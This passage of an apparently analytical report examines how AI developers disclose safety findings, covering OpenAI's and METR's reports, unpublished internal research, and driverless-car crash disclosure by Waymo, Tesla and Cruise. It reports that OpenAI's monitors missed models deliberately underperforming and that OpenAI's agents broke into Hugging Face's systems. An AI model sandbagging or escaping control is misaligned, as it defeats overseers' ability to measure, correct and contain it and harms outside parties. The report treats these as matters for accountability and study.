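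Nobody outside OpenAI was likely to force it to disclose this. If OpenAI had published only an average across equal numbers of the two kinds of task, the score would have been an unremarkable 13%. The report also created some legal risk. California sued OpenAI twelve days later over its loss of control of its agents, and the state could quote the report's admission that the monitors missed deliberate underperformance. Still, no user had been injured, so the report gave no family evidence for a claim. Developers seem most willing to publish bad news about strange model behaviour, which interests researchers and harms few people. The main exception is OpenAI's estimate of how many users may be suicidal.

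The day after OpenAI's report, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data from Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

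METR also concluded that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had understated the acceleration. This criticism is more serious than the one about redactions, because the risk report goes to Anthropic's board as well as to the public. METR could make it only because it had seen data that readers of the report had not. On November 10 Anthropic announced, in an amended filing to investors, that it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Five days is a short time to reach such a conclusion, so Anthropic may already have been preparing the announcement.

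Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) take the reason for the redactions seriously, since news of fast internal progress could make rivals race. But the reason is also convenient for the company, because it covers the evidence outsiders could use to judge it. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they propose a way to tell justified redactions from convenient ones. Independent evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive details, but the evaluators would control the text and say whether the omissions affected their conclusions. METR did something close to this when it told readers that the most informative evidence had been removed.

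Such reviews are still small. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators with employee-like access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that companies may worry that such evaluators will uncover conduct that exposes the companies to lawsuits, a fear that also keeps some results unpublished.

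### Safety research that stays inside

Developers also decide which of their safety studies to publish. A 2025 forum post, *On closed-door AI safety research*, collected accounts from current and former staff at three companies. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote of its safety work that "Most of the work which is done isn't published". Another former employee, Steven Adler, said he had met resistance to research that drew attention to the most extreme risks. A third said it was much harder to publish work on a policy problem without offering a solution. Leo Gao, who worked at OpenAI at the time, said the company does publish most of its research on those extreme risks, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure.

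The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some papers on generative AI for six months before publication. Former researchers said the company had become wary of papers that made its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. Two Anthropic researchers described a freer system, in which teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it up. In the earlier account, teams also weighed the commercial cost.

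These are a few people's recollections, and the post describes parts of its argument as speculative. There are also harmless reasons for not publishing. Writing a good paper takes weeks, small engineering improvements rarely deserve one, and a paper on how to get past a model's safeguards could help attackers. The post argues that companies may have self-interested reasons too. A company might want to be the only one with a safe product, or might not disclose a safety method because the method would be expensive to use and critics would ask why the company wasn't using it.

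Because of the first reason, rivals release models that are more dangerous than they need to be. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but as far as the post's author could tell, the agreement did not cover methods for making models safer. The second reason resembles Meta's alleged treatment of its research on children, though nobody has produced comparable documents about an AI developer.

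### Crash records of driverless cars

Companies that build driverless cars face the same choice. *On closed-door AI safety research* discusses a 2025 interview study by Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues, which found that people in the industry saw knowledge about crashes as a competitive advantage rather than something to share for the public good.

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, is the most open about its results. It publishes its crash counts, its driverless mileage and a comparison with human drivers, and it lets anyone download the data. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reported the company's finding that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, and the result depends on which human drivers they chose for comparison.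 An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims, which Waymo does not control, and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury over 25 million miles.

Tesla has been less open than Waymo. Since 2021 the federal road-safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and it publishes the reports. In 2025 Tesla marked its descriptions of what happened in its robotaxi crashes as confidential, while Waymo left its own public. Readers could see that a Tesla robotaxi had crashed but not how. Tesla also publishes figures for miles driven per crash, but its cars with driver assistance cover many of those miles on motorways, where crashes are rarer for everyone.

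Some passengers probably treat Tesla's missing descriptions as bad news, as the unravelling argument predicts, but people still ride in its cars. Waymo's openness may also result from its good record rather than cause it, since a company with 82% fewer injury crashes has good reason to advertise them. The federal rule is useful because it also produces a minimum public record for companies with worse results. AI developers have no equivalent, because the state laws keep their incident reports confidential.

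Concealing part of a crash was very expensive for Cruise, General Motors' driverless car subsidiary. In October 2023 a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first accounts to the press and to some officials left out the dragging. California suspended its driverless permit within weeks. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business. The fine was trivial for General Motors, but the lost permit took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads. An AI developer does not need a permit to release a chatbot, so no official could suspend one to punish it for hiding a bad result.
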